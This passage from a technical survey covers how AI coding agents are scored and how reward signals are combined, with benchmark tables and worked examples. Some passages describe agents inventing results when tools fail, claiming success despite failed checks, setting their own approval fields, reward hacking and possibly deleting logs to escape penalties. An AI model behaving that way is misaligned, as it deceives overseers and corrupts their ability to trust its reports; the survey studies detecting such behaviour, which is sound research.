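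All three parts of the formula are true, so the system correctly flags the memo, whereas the same model called the agent honest when used as an ordinary judge. If the memo had included the sentence "coverage of these issues is limited", and the model had mistaken it for a disclosure, the formula would have come out false and the solver could not have detected the mistake.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining errors come from breaking down requests and extracting facts. The solver never receives the agent's explanations, but a model still reads the final message to decide whether the agent disclosed a problem, so their description of the system as immune to persuasion is too strong.

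They compared the system with ordinary judges on three benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.5 throughout. Agent-SafetyBench tests for unsafe behaviour, VitaBench tests whether agents respect constraints in tasks such as food delivery and travel, and Deceivers tests whether agents invent results when their tools fail. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven agents.

| Method | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench | Deceivers |
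|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Verdict after step-by-step reasoning | 58.9% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| Verdict with labelled examples | 59.8% | 64.9% | 69.4% |
| Verdict from an organised record | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| Judge that writes Python checks | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

Zhou and colleagues describe six baselines, but their main results include only these five. The sixth, which extracts facts first and then lets the model reach a verdict without a solver, would have been the most informative comparison. Once every fact has a fixed value, an ordinary program could evaluate the same formula and get the same answer, so the gain may come mostly from asking narrow questions and combining the answers in code rather than from formal proof.

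Models also supplied much of the ground truth. According to the main text, the labels came from a majority vote among three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and according to the appendix, Opus alone was the reference for VitaBench. The baselines used Opus too, so this doesn't obviously favour FormalJudge over them, but people might have disagreed with some of the labels.

The labels for Deceivers come from the design of the experiment. Zhou and colleagues broke the agents' tools and expected deception wherever an agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. The formula for the failed briefing nearly matches this definition, which probably explains much of the 93.7%. A judge with 7 billion parameters stayed above 90% on agents ten times its size, which is good evidence that even a small model can extract these facts reliably. The result is only weak evidence that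 the method would catch deception that nobody had written a formula for.

### Who decides what code can check

In all these systems, a person or model must decide which criteria code can check. A developer who writes a short list of criteria can sort them by hand. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) considers agents that must follow rules written by others, such as bank policies and financial regulations, which contain too many conditions for a person to sort. Suppose a rule requires a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement.

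Sending the date comparison to a judge wastes a model call, but the expense shows up on the bill. The opposite mistake, sending "material" to code, is harder to notice. The program may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the resulting verdicts look like any others. Rhodes calls this second mistake *over-claiming*.

Rhodes tested whether models can do the sorting, using 73 conditions from the rules of a deployed credit agent. Four models classified each condition as checkable by code or in need of judgement. According to the rule set's own labels, 24 needed judgement. GPT-4o wrongly assigned 71% of those 24 to code, Claude Sonnet 62%, Llama 3.1 46% and Claude Opus 29%.

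With only 24 conditions, the 95% confidence intervals are about 35 percentage points wide, so the rates are very uncertain. The labels are also debatable, because 20 of the 24 were marked as needing both code and judgement. Rhodes counted these as judgement, which is reasonable if the whole condition goes to one scorer. But some might be easy to sort if a developer split them again.

The models' caution varied with the text, so choosing a cautious model doesn't solve the problem. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, GPT-4o over-claimed only 1% of the time but sent 74% of the checkable conditions to a judge. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear-cut cases. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the only reasoning model Rhodes added was a small one, so current models may do better.

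Agreement among models didn't settle the matter either. All four models said that code could check 41 of the credit agent's conditions, and they were wrong about seven. Rhodes therefore proposes to write the check and test how it behaves. The procedure, called COVER, uses the models' agreement only to decide which conditions to try first. A model then writes a check for the condition, and the check has to pass four tests:

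- It does more than hand the original question back to a model.
- It reads only fields that the agent can't write.
- Its result changes when the relevant fields change.
- Its result stays the same when the record has different wording but the same meaning.

If the check fails any test, the condition goes to a judge. Rhodes ran the procedure on 36 artificial records of agents' sessions.

| How conditions reach code | Sent to code | Wrongly sent | Share correctly sent |
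|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 73 | 24 | 67.1% |
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 | 82.9% |
| The written check passes the tests | 20 | 3 | 85.0% |

COVER's improvement over agreement is negligible, and it automates half as much. Rhodes had hoped for higher precision at a similar level of automation and reports that COVER did not achieve this.

A fact that a program checks can itself depend on a model's judgement. One check tested whether the agent had given restructuring advice by reading a yes-or-no value called `agent_gave_restructuring_advice`. The code is simple, but a model has to fill in the value by interpreting what counts as advice. Asking the model five times didn't expose the problem, because it gave the same answer each time. FormalJudge has the same weakness when a model decides whether an answer is "substantive".

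### Sorting the criteria for the refund function

A developer can sort the criteria for a single repair by hand. *AgentLens* (2026), by Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, describes a practical way to divide them for coding agents. Programs run the tests, search for code errors and confirm that no files outside a permitted set have changed. Judges read the whole session to assess things like whether the agent followed instructions and used its tools sensibly. In one set of 32 reviews, seven flagged unreliable testing or reporting, including cases where the agent claimed success in its final message although the log recorded failed checks.

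Here is one way to sort six criteria for the refund function.

| Criterion | Scorer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The jacket order returns $90 | Program check | The function's output |
| Orders without a coupon get the same refund as before | Program check | Old and new outputs for past orders |
| Only the refund file changes | Program check | The list of changed files |
| The agent sends no real refund while testing | Program check | The payment company's log |
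| The finance manager approved the new rule | Judge | The manager's messages |
| The code is easy to maintain | Learned reward model | The code, scored by a model trained on reviewers' past choices |

A program can't verify the manager's approval from the form that accompanies each change. It can check that the `finance_approved` field is set to "true", but the agent fills in the form, so the check would show only that the agent claims to have approval. Rhodes found the same problem in the credit agent's rules, one of which forbids setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent.

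The real evidence is in the manager's messages. If the manager wrote "Looks right, but let's talk on Thursday", someone has to decide whether that counts as approval. The shop could avoid the question by adding an approval button that only the manager can press. Code could then check the criterion without any change to its wording. So whether code can check a criterion depends partly on what the shop records and who can alter the record.

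If the shop has too few past reviews to train a reward model, the last criterion can go to a judge instead.

### Using the strongest evidence and withholding a verdict

Sometimes more than one scorer could handle a criterion, or the best one lacks the evidence it needs. *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) describes an agent system that orders its checks by the strength of their evidence. The system uses executable tests, exact matches, format checks and reproducible calculations wherever they are available. It turns to an outside evaluator only when they aren't, and the developer fixes that evaluator's instructions, model version and settings in advance.

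The verdict can be "pass", "fail" or "indeterminate". If it is "fail" or "indeterminate", the system looks for what the agent lacked, such as a file, a tool, a permission or enough time. It adds only what seems to be missing and tries again. The agent can request a permission but can't grant it to itself. If the system finds no cause or no safe remedy, it stops without reporting success.

Suppose the payment company's log is unavailable when the shop checks whether the agent sent any real refunds. The agent's statement that it sent none is weak evidence, and treating the missing log as a pass could hide a payment to a real customer. The shop can record the result as indeterminate until it gets the log.

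Babu's experiments test how well the system adjusts the agent's resources, so they don't show how much the ordering improves the verdicts. A fixed ordering can also mislead, because the ranking should depend on what is being checked. A test is better evidence than a judge's opinion about whether the function returns 90, but many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs over an arbitrary name.

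Withholding a verdict is harder in training, where each rollout needs a number. Suppose three attempts score 1, 0 and 1, and the fourth is indeterminate because a log is missing. If the developer counts it as 0, the GRPO advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so training discourages the fourth attempt as strongly as the known failure. If the developer leaves it out of the group, the other three get +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71, and the policy learns nothing from the fourth. Leaving it out is fair if the log was missing by accident, but if the agent deleted or disabled the log, the agent would escape the penalty.

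## Merging several scores into one number

A developer can have several scorers rate the same action and merge their scores, instead of assigning each criterion to one scorer. If the tests, a reward model and a judge all assess the same patch, one may catch a mistake that the others miss. The developer then needs an *aggregation rule*, a formula that combines the scores into one number. When the scorers disagree, the choice of formula can determine which patch ranks highest.

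Suppose the agent writes three patches for the refund function, and each scorer marks them between 0 and 1.

| Patch | Tests (t) | Reward model (m) | Judge (j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes the tests but is hard to read | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B: neatly written but fails the tests | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C: passes the tests but also changes the checkout page | 1 | 0.65 | 0.1 |

### Five rules and what they assume

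The simplest rule is a *weighted sum*, Σ w·s, where each mark s has a weight w. It assumes that a good mark from one scorer can always make up for a bad mark from another, at a fixed rate. With equal weights, the three patches score 0.57, 0.60 and 0.58, so B comes first. B scores a full point lower than C on the tests but 1.05 points higher on the other two marks combined. This ranking is fragile, because C comes first if the developer raises the weight of the tests from 33% to 35% and splits the rest equally.

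If one scorer fails the patch, a *gate* cancels the credit from the others. Here the score is t × (m + j)/2, which gives A 0.35, B 0 and C 0.375. A developer who uses this rule believes that neat code can't make up for a failed test. A high mark from one of the other two scorers can still offset a low mark from the other, so C wins even though the judge gave it a very low mark for the change to the checkout page.

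The *minimum*, min(t, m, j), scores each patch by its worst mark, so A wins with 0.3 against C's 0.1. This suits a developer who most wants to avoid a serious flaw. It assumes that a 0.3 from the reward model is as bad as a 0.3 from the judge, which is rarely true of two scorers built in different ways. Replacing the judge's marks with their square roots would leave its ranking of the patches unchanged but raise its mark for C to 0.32, and C would win.

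With *ordered tiers*, the developer compares patches on the most important scorer and uses the next one only to break ties. The combined score is M·t + m, where M is large enough that no value of m can make up for a failed test. SWE-RM's combined reward treats resolved and unresolved attempts in nearly this way. C wins if the reward model breaks the tie, and A wins if the judge does. The rule works best when the first scorer gives only pass or fail. If it gives finely graded scores, ties are rare and the other scorers rarely affect the result.

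*Constrained optimisation* maximises one score while requiring a minimum level on the others. A developer could ask for the highest m among patches with t = 1 and j ≥ 0.3, and only A qualifies. In training, the requirement usually applies to the average over many attempts. The algorithm then maximises m + λ(j − c), where c is the required average for the judge and λ is a weight. This is a weighted sum, but the algorithm adjusts the weight during training, raising λ while the average is below c and lowering it when the average is above. But an average is weak protection against rare disasters, since a required average of 0.95 allows one attempt in twenty to score 0 if the rest score 1.

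| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted sum | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 | B |
| Test gate, then mean of the other two | 0.35 | 0 | 0.375 | C |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | A |
| Tiers: tests, then reward model (t + m) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.65 | C |
| Highest m with t = 1 and j ≥ 0.3 | 0.3 | Excluded | Excluded | A |

Developers of chat models used several of these rules before coding agents became common. In OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, a safety method from 2024, a language model judged whether simple statements about an answer were true, such as "the answer contains an apology". The method then added a weighted sum of the results to a reward model's score. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) mentions a system from 2023 that used a threshold rule to combine helpfulness and safety scores, and work from 2024 that treated helpfulness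 and harmlessness as a constrained optimization problem.

The right way to combine the scores depends partly on whether they measure the same thing. If all three estimate whether the patch is correct, averaging makes sense because independent errors partly cancel, and a developer can estimate the weights from how often the scorers agree. If the scores measure different things, such as correctness and readability, the weights represent how much of one the shop would give up for the other.

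A gate also depends heavily on the accuracy of the scorer that controls it. If the tests reject B only because it uses an unexpected function name, high scores from the other scorers can't reverse the rejection, even though B may well be the best patch.

### Grading within the passes and within the failures

The test gate gives B the same score as an empty patch, and if every attempt fails, the policy learns nothing. HERO, a mathematics system that Tao and colleagues built at Meta, deals with this by using a program to sort answers into passes and failures and a learned reward model to grade the answers within each group.

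The design grew out of their comparison of scorers on 750 mathematics answers, which gave the following recall and precision.

| Scorer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Strict matching program | 10.1% | 97.5% |
| General matching library | 38.6% | 96.1% |
| More flexible matching program | 68.4% | 100% |
| Language model trained to compare answers | 49.5% | 89.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% |
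| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% |

Even the best program misses nearly a third of the right answers. The reward model misses far fewer at a low threshold, but about a third of the answers it accepts are wrong. At a threshold of 7, more than a fifth of the accepted answers are still wrong, and the reward model no longer has better recall than the program.

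HERO rescales the reward model's scores separately for the passes and the failures in each group of attempts. For an answer with score s, it calculates

p = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where the lowest and highest scores come from answers with the same verdict. With a range of a, the reward is

- 1 − a + 2a·p if the answer passes
- −a + 2a·p if the answer fails.

With a = 0.1, passing answers score between 0.9 and 1.1, and failing answers score between −0.1 and 0.1. The example below shows an invented group of six answers and the resulting GRPO advantages.

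| Program's verdict | Reward model's score | p | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7 | 1 | 1.10 | +1.18 |
| Pass | 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.99 |
| Pass | 3 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.79 |
| Fail | 6 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.75 |
| Fail | 2 | 0.2 | −0.06 | −1.06 |
| Fail | 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −1.14 |

With the program alone, the advantages would be +1 for every pass and −1 for every failure. The reward model gives one failed answer a 6, which is higher than its scores for two of the passes, but HERO still ranks that answer below them. If the program rejected it by mistake, training still makes a correct answer less likely, though slightly less strongly than with the program alone.

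Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems, with rewards from HERO, the program alone or the reward model alone. The table shows the model's average accuracy on two sets of hard-to-check problems, where GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer.

| Training problems | HERO | Program only | Reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 66.3% | 57.1% | 54.6% |
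| Hard to check | 56.5% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| Half of each | 64.1% | 58.9% | 54.0% |

HERO came first in every row and also led on easily checked test problems. After training on easily checked problems, it scored 62.0% on these test problems, compared with 58.3% for the program and 56.4% for the reward model. The gain is smallest with hard-to-check training problems, where the program's verdicts are least reliable. Tao and colleagues chose those problems because a generated answer had failed the program's check, so the model may simply have answered some of them wrong.

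With a second, weaker base model trained on easily checked problems, HERO again had the best average on the hard-to-check tests, 32.6% against 30.3% for the program alone. But the program alone did better on one of the two test sets, 31.6% to 28.4%.

Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from grading the failures. Grading only the failures brought accuracy to 61.4% on easily checked problems and 68.4% on hard-to-check ones, while the full system reached 62.0% and 73.2%. Replacing the reward model with one about ten times larger changed little.

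There is less evidence that the reward model can grade answers that got the same verdict from the program. In groups with both passes and failures, it usually ranked the passes higher, with a median AUC of 0.92. But HERO uses the program, not the reward model, to separate passes from failures, and this AUC doesn't measure whether the reward model scores the better of two failures higher.

### Why simple blending failed

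Tao and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the program's verdict and the reward model's score, giving the program a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. On hard-to-check problems, the three blends scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, compared with 73.2% for HERO. These figures appear to come from just one of the two hard-to-check sets, because HERO's result is 73.2% only on that set. The program alone scored 61.0% there, so adding the reward model through a weighted sum brought almost no improvement.

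They explain that the unrestricted reward model's score blurs the line between right and wrong answers. The scale of the scores may add to the problem, because the program's verdict is 0 or 1 while the reward model's scores run well above 7. In the comparison of scorers, a third of the wrong answers scored at least 3, while about one right answer in twelve scored below 1. If the blend used these raw scores with equal weights, a wrong answer with a score of 3 would get 1.5, and a right answer with a score below 1 would get less than 1.

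A scorer's influence on a sum depends on its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a judge's marks out of 10 have a standard deviation of 2, equal weights give the judge four times the influence. A developer who adjusts the weights without checking these spreads doesn't know how much influence each scorer has relative to the others.

### When small differences cause large updates

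HERO's narrow ranges limit the reward model's influence when a group contains both passes and failures. But suppose all four attempts fail, and the reward model scores them 2.02, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.00. HERO turns these scores into rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1. If training then divides the rewards by their standard deviation, 0.07, the advantages become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

The division therefore enlarges small differences between failures, as it did with the self-judge's bonuses. A gap of two hundredths between the best and worst failures now has more effect than the difference between a pass and a failure in a group with two ordinary passes and two ordinary failures, where the advantages are +1 and −1. If training only subtracts the mean, the all-failed group gets advantages of +0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, and the mixed group gets ±0.5.

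HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more, so that training concentrates on problems where the attempts differ. Tao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on easily checked problems and from 69.4% to 73.2% on hard-to-check ones. Later dividing by the standard deviation of that problem's rewards would cancel the weight. Unless the gain was due to chance, their training probably skips the division or applies the weight afterwards.

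Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found evidence that this kind of rescaling can do damage. An earlier method penalises long correct answers by how many standard deviations each one lies above the group's average length. On easy problems, a model's answers are all about equally long, so a few extra words can bring a heavy penalty. After 800 training steps with this method, a small model scored 60.5% on MATH500, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. It had learned to leave out necessary steps. With a penalty one-twentieth as strong, it still scored only 76.0%.

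Li and colleagues also prove that weakening a length penalty can't protect every right answer from a negative advantage. When all the answers in a group are right, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO's advantages must sum to zero, so right answers that are longer than average get negative advantages however small the penalty is. Li and colleagues therefore leave such groups out of training. A developer could leave out HERO's all-failed groups for the same reason, but would lose the signal that the reward model was supposed to add.

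### Normalising each reward separately

The same division can also hide real differences. Suppose the agent makes two attempts, and two pass-or-fail rewards cover the tests and the format of the commit message. The first attempt fails both. If the second passes one of them, the totals are (0, 1), and if it passes both, the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because doubling the gap also doubles the standard deviation. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of attempts. With the version used elsewhere in these examples, they would be −1 and +1.)

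Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that passing both should produce a stronger update than passing one. Their method, from the chip company NVIDIA, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A_i = Σ w_k · (r_ik − mean_k) / (standard deviation_k),

where r_ik is attempt i's score on reward k. The advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71 when the second attempt passes one reward, but they become −1.41 and +1.41 when it passes both. GDPO then rescales the results over the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make every update larger.

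GDPO can also change the balance within a group when there are more attempts. In this invented example, only one attempt passes the tests, but its commit message has the wrong format.

| Attempt | Tests | Message format | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before batch rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

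GRPO reinforces the working repair no more than either of the two broken patches with tidy messages. GDPO reinforces the repair more, but only because fewer attempts passed the tests than had tidy messages. If the two columns were swapped, so that two attempts passed the tests and only one had a tidy message, GDPO would have reinforced the attempt with the tidy message more.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can separate attempts with equal totals. In their example, three attempts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. But the two rewards are exact opposites once normalised, so with equal weights they cancel and all three advantages are still zero. Unequal weights would separate the attempts under both GDPO and GRPO.

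Separate normalisation helps most when the rewards have very different scales. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without reference answers, using two rewards from the model itself. One is agreement, the share of its attempts that reach the same answer (between 0 and 1), and the other is a measure of its confidence in each word. When they added the two before normalising, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates as agreement, and accuracy fell. Normalising each reward separately avoided this, but training still broke down around step 240 until they added another safeguard.

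Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. For tool use, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call the right functions in the right format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and produced the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. Skipping the division therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy learns from every reward, though it may keep small differences small.

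In mathematics, models earned rewards for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult competition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.8% before this training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. GDPO kept accuracy nearly unchanged while reducing the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%. With larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate in several comparisons, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers.

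In programming tasks with a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO and GRPO were about equally good at passing tests, but GDPO produced somewhat fewer errors. The claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is therefore too strong when applied to accuracy, though GDPO had a fairly steady advantage on the secondary rewards.

### The case for a correctness gate

Weights and normalisation do not stop a policy from concentrating on the easiest reward. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the models learned to write short answers within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

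They then gave an answer credit for being short only if it was also correct, which improved a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME.

| Method | Accuracy without gate | Accuracy with gate | Overlong answers without gate | Overlong answers with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

The extra accuracy came with more long answers, a trade that a developer who puts correctness first would probably accept. With the gate, changing the weight also affected length more predictably.

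In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent with 4 billion parameters on a sum of five terms. One term was F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference, and another rewarded answers that matched the retrieved text. The other three penalized excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on separate questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%, and training collapsed at about step 1,300.

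Verma replaced the sum with

reward = F1 + g(F1) × (the other four terms), where g(F1) = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1)).

The gate g is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Suppose one answer has no overlap with the reference but earns 0.6 from the other terms, while another has an F1 of 0.5 and earns 0.1 from them. A plain sum gives both answers 0.6. With the gate, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.53. Because g rises gradually with F1, a partly correct answer can still earn some credit for good searching.

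According to Verma, the gate ended the reward hacking. The evidence is from small-budget runs, and some of the early evaluations used only about 36 questions per data set. In a later comparison, a version without the gate did worse than the gated one but did not collapse, so the plain sum can't fully explain the first failure. A version with F1 alone collapsed after it began making far too many searches. The other four terms therefore seem useful, as long as the agent can't earn them with a wrong answer.

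Verma warns that a gate can leave a policy with nothing to learn from. If nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the other terms have no effect. In that case, Verma suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

This formula also cancels penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that fails gets 0 whether it made one search or fifty. That may be acceptable for wasted searches, but it would be dangerous for serious side effects. If the coding agent fails to repair the refund function and also emails every customer, a correctness gate around all the other terms would remove the penalty for the emails. A developer should keep such penalties outside the gate, or give them a separate gate that cancels the credit for a correct repair.

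### Soft gates that multiply

A hard gate needs a clear point at which an answer counts as correct. When the main score comes from a reward model, any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and an answer just above it can earn much more than one just below. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the scores. In their method, GR3, a response with quality R and length ℓ gets

R × 1 / (1 + α·ℓ / average length in the group),

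where α sets the strength of the length penalty.

Suppose a shorter answer raises the length factor from 0.6 to 0.8. In a sum where that factor has a weight of 0.5, the policy gains 0.1 whether the answer is good or useless. With multiplication, it gains 0.18 if the quality is 0.9 but only 0.02 if the quality is 0.1, so multiplication rewards brevity most when the answer is good. When the quality score R can only be 0 or 1, multiplication works like a hard gate, because a wrong answer gets 0 at any length.

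Li and colleagues tested this against sums with several different weights. Every sum rapidly shortened the answers and damaged the main reward, while multiplication did not. For chat answers, they also tried hard gates with different thresholds on a reward model's score. All of the gates ended with a lower reward than ordinary GRPO and made the answers too short.

| Task and base model | Method | Score | Average tokens |
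|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 57.1 | 11,079 |
| | GR3 | 60.1 | 7,923 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench), 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 42.4 | 10,956 |
| | GR3 | 41.6 | 7,504 |
| Chat (Arena-Hard-Auto), 8 billion parameters | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 |

GR3 saved many tokens and usually kept or improved the score, though programming scores fell slightly. In the chat experiment, α was 0.00133, so an answer of average length lost 0.13% of its score and one twice as long lost 0.27%. Yet the answers were half as long as with ordinary GRPO. The most likely reason is again the division by the standard deviation, which turns tiny differences in score into substantial advantages when a group's quality scores are close.

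Multiplying scores works only if they are never negative and have a meaningful zero. If a reward model gives an answer −2, a length penalty of 0.5 raises the score to −1. Li and colleagues avoid this by converting the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1. Their second factor was the length of the answer, which a program can measure exactly. Multiplying by a judge's mark would work the same way, but a mistaken mark near 0 would remove almost all the credit for a correct repair.

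### Counting the same thing twice

Adding scores also gives too much weight to a quality that several scorers largely share. If a developer adds a second judge that always gives the same mark as the first, the judges' opinion counts double even though the second judge adds no information. Correlated scores have the same effect to a lesser degree. Gates make this more common because all the rewards behind the same gate drop to zero together.

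Suppose a developer normalises the test score and a judge's score, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the total has a correlation of 0.89 with the tests and 0.45 with the judge. If they have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the total has a correlation of 0.98 with the tests and 0.91 with the judge. The total is then almost as strongly correlated with the judge as with the tests, even though the judge has half the weight.

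WAS-PO, the method that Olaleye and colleagues propose, removes the overlap before it adds the rewards. It estimates Σ, the matrix of correlations between the rewards, and calculates

A = w · Σ^(−1/2) · (normalised rewards),

where w holds the developer's weights. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), known as *whitening*, produces components that are uncorrelated but stay as close as possible to the original rewards. The weights then apply to those components.

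WAS-PO is a correction if the developer intends the judge's weight to apply only to what the judge adds beyond the tests. If a weight of 0.5 instead means that each point from the judge is worth half a point from the tests, correlation is no reason to change anything. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge both readings and choose the first.

Whitening can even reverse a reward. With two rewards of weights a and b, where a is larger, the direct weight on the second becomes negative when their correlation exceeds

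2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.5, this threshold is 0.8, where the whitened weights on the tests and the judge are 1.12 and 0. At 0.9, they are about 1.33 and −0.25, so among patches with the same test result, training favours those the judge scores lower.

This happened in an experiment with school mathematics problems. One reward, with a weight of 1, was given for correct answers, and another, with a weight of 0.3, for correct answers in the requested format. Their correlation was about 0.98 early in training, far above the threshold of 0.55. During training, accuracy kept rising but the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, because the model had learned to give correct answers without the requested format. With GDPO, both rewards rose.

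Olaleye and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call functions, using two, three or four rewards. The table gives the average weighted reward during training and the accuracy score on 500 unseen prompts. Training rewards can be compared only within a row because the maximum possible reward depends on the number of rewards.

| Rewards | Measure | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
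| Two | Training reward | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| | Accuracy on new prompts | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | Training reward | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 |
| | Accuracy on new prompts | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | Training reward | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 |
| | Accuracy on new prompts | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three and four rewards, WAS-PO earned more reward than GDPO in all ten paired training runs, but it was no more accurate on new prompts. With four rewards it was clearly less accurate, although that comparison covers only two runs per method. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy on new tasks. The results also weaken the case for GDPO, since with two and four rewards plain GRPO was slightly more accurate on new prompts.

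WAS-PO also normalises over the whole batch instead of within each group. This change may explain part of the higher training reward, but the experiments with three and four rewards don't separate its effect from that of whitening. When all four attempts in a group passed the gate, GDPO scaled up small differences in their length scores to the same size as large ones, much as in the all-failed group above. Normalising over the batch keeps such differences small.

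Olaleye and colleagues advise merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or leaving them unwhitened. In the refund example, the developer could average the marks from two judges that nearly always agree, then choose one weight for the average.

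## Whether the scorers make the same mistakes

A second scorer can correct the first only when the first is wrong and the second is right. So two fairly accurate scorers may be no better together than one alone if they accept the same wrong actions.

Suppose half of the agent's edits to the refund code are right. The tests accept 90% of the right edits and 20% of the wrong ones, and a judge accepts 80% and 30%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an accepted edit is right:

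P(right | accepted) = P(accepted | right) × P(right) / P(accepted).

For the tests alone, this is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. The table shows what happens to 100 right and 100 wrong edits when the developer also requires the judge's approval.

| Accepted by | Right edits | Wrong edits | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Judge | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Both, with independent errors | 72 | 6 | 92% |
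| Both, if the judge accepts every wrong edit that the tests accept | 72 | 20 | 78% |

In the last row, the judge's approvals of right edits are still independent of the tests. Requiring its approval discards 18 right edits and no wrong ones, so an edit that passes both is less likely to be right than one known only to have passed the tests. Because the judge accepts 80% of right edits, adding it helps only if it accepts fewer than 80% of the wrong edits that pass the tests, which means fewer than 16 of the 20.

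In the last row, the judge's verdict is still informative, but in reverse, since all 18 edits that it rejects after the tests accept them are right. A developer who knew this could use the verdict, but would draw the wrong conclusion by assuming that approval always makes an edit more likely to be right.

Shared mistakes do less harm when they are mistaken rejections. If the judge rejects all 10 right edits that the tests reject, and the errors on wrong edits are independent, both scorers accept 80 right edits and 6 wrong ones. About 93% of the edits they both accept are then right, slightly more than if all their errors were independent.

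### Tests and a learned scorer with different weaknesses

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *R2E-Gym* that generated tests and a learned scorer made up for some of each other's weaknesses. Their coding agent attempted each problem in SWE-bench Verified 26 times. It solved 34.4% of the problems with a single attempt, and at least one of the 26 attempts was right for 64.4% of the problems.

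The test-based scorer uses a second agent trained to write tests that reproduce the reported bug. It favours patches that do best on the project's existing tests and counts how many of the generated tests each patch passes. The learned scorer reads the whole trajectory and, like SWE-RM, estimates the probability of success from the probabilities of the words YES and NO. As the number of attempts grew, the success rate levelled off at 43.7% with the test-based scorer and 42.8% with the learned scorer.

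For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, or failed even on the correct fix. For a few problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

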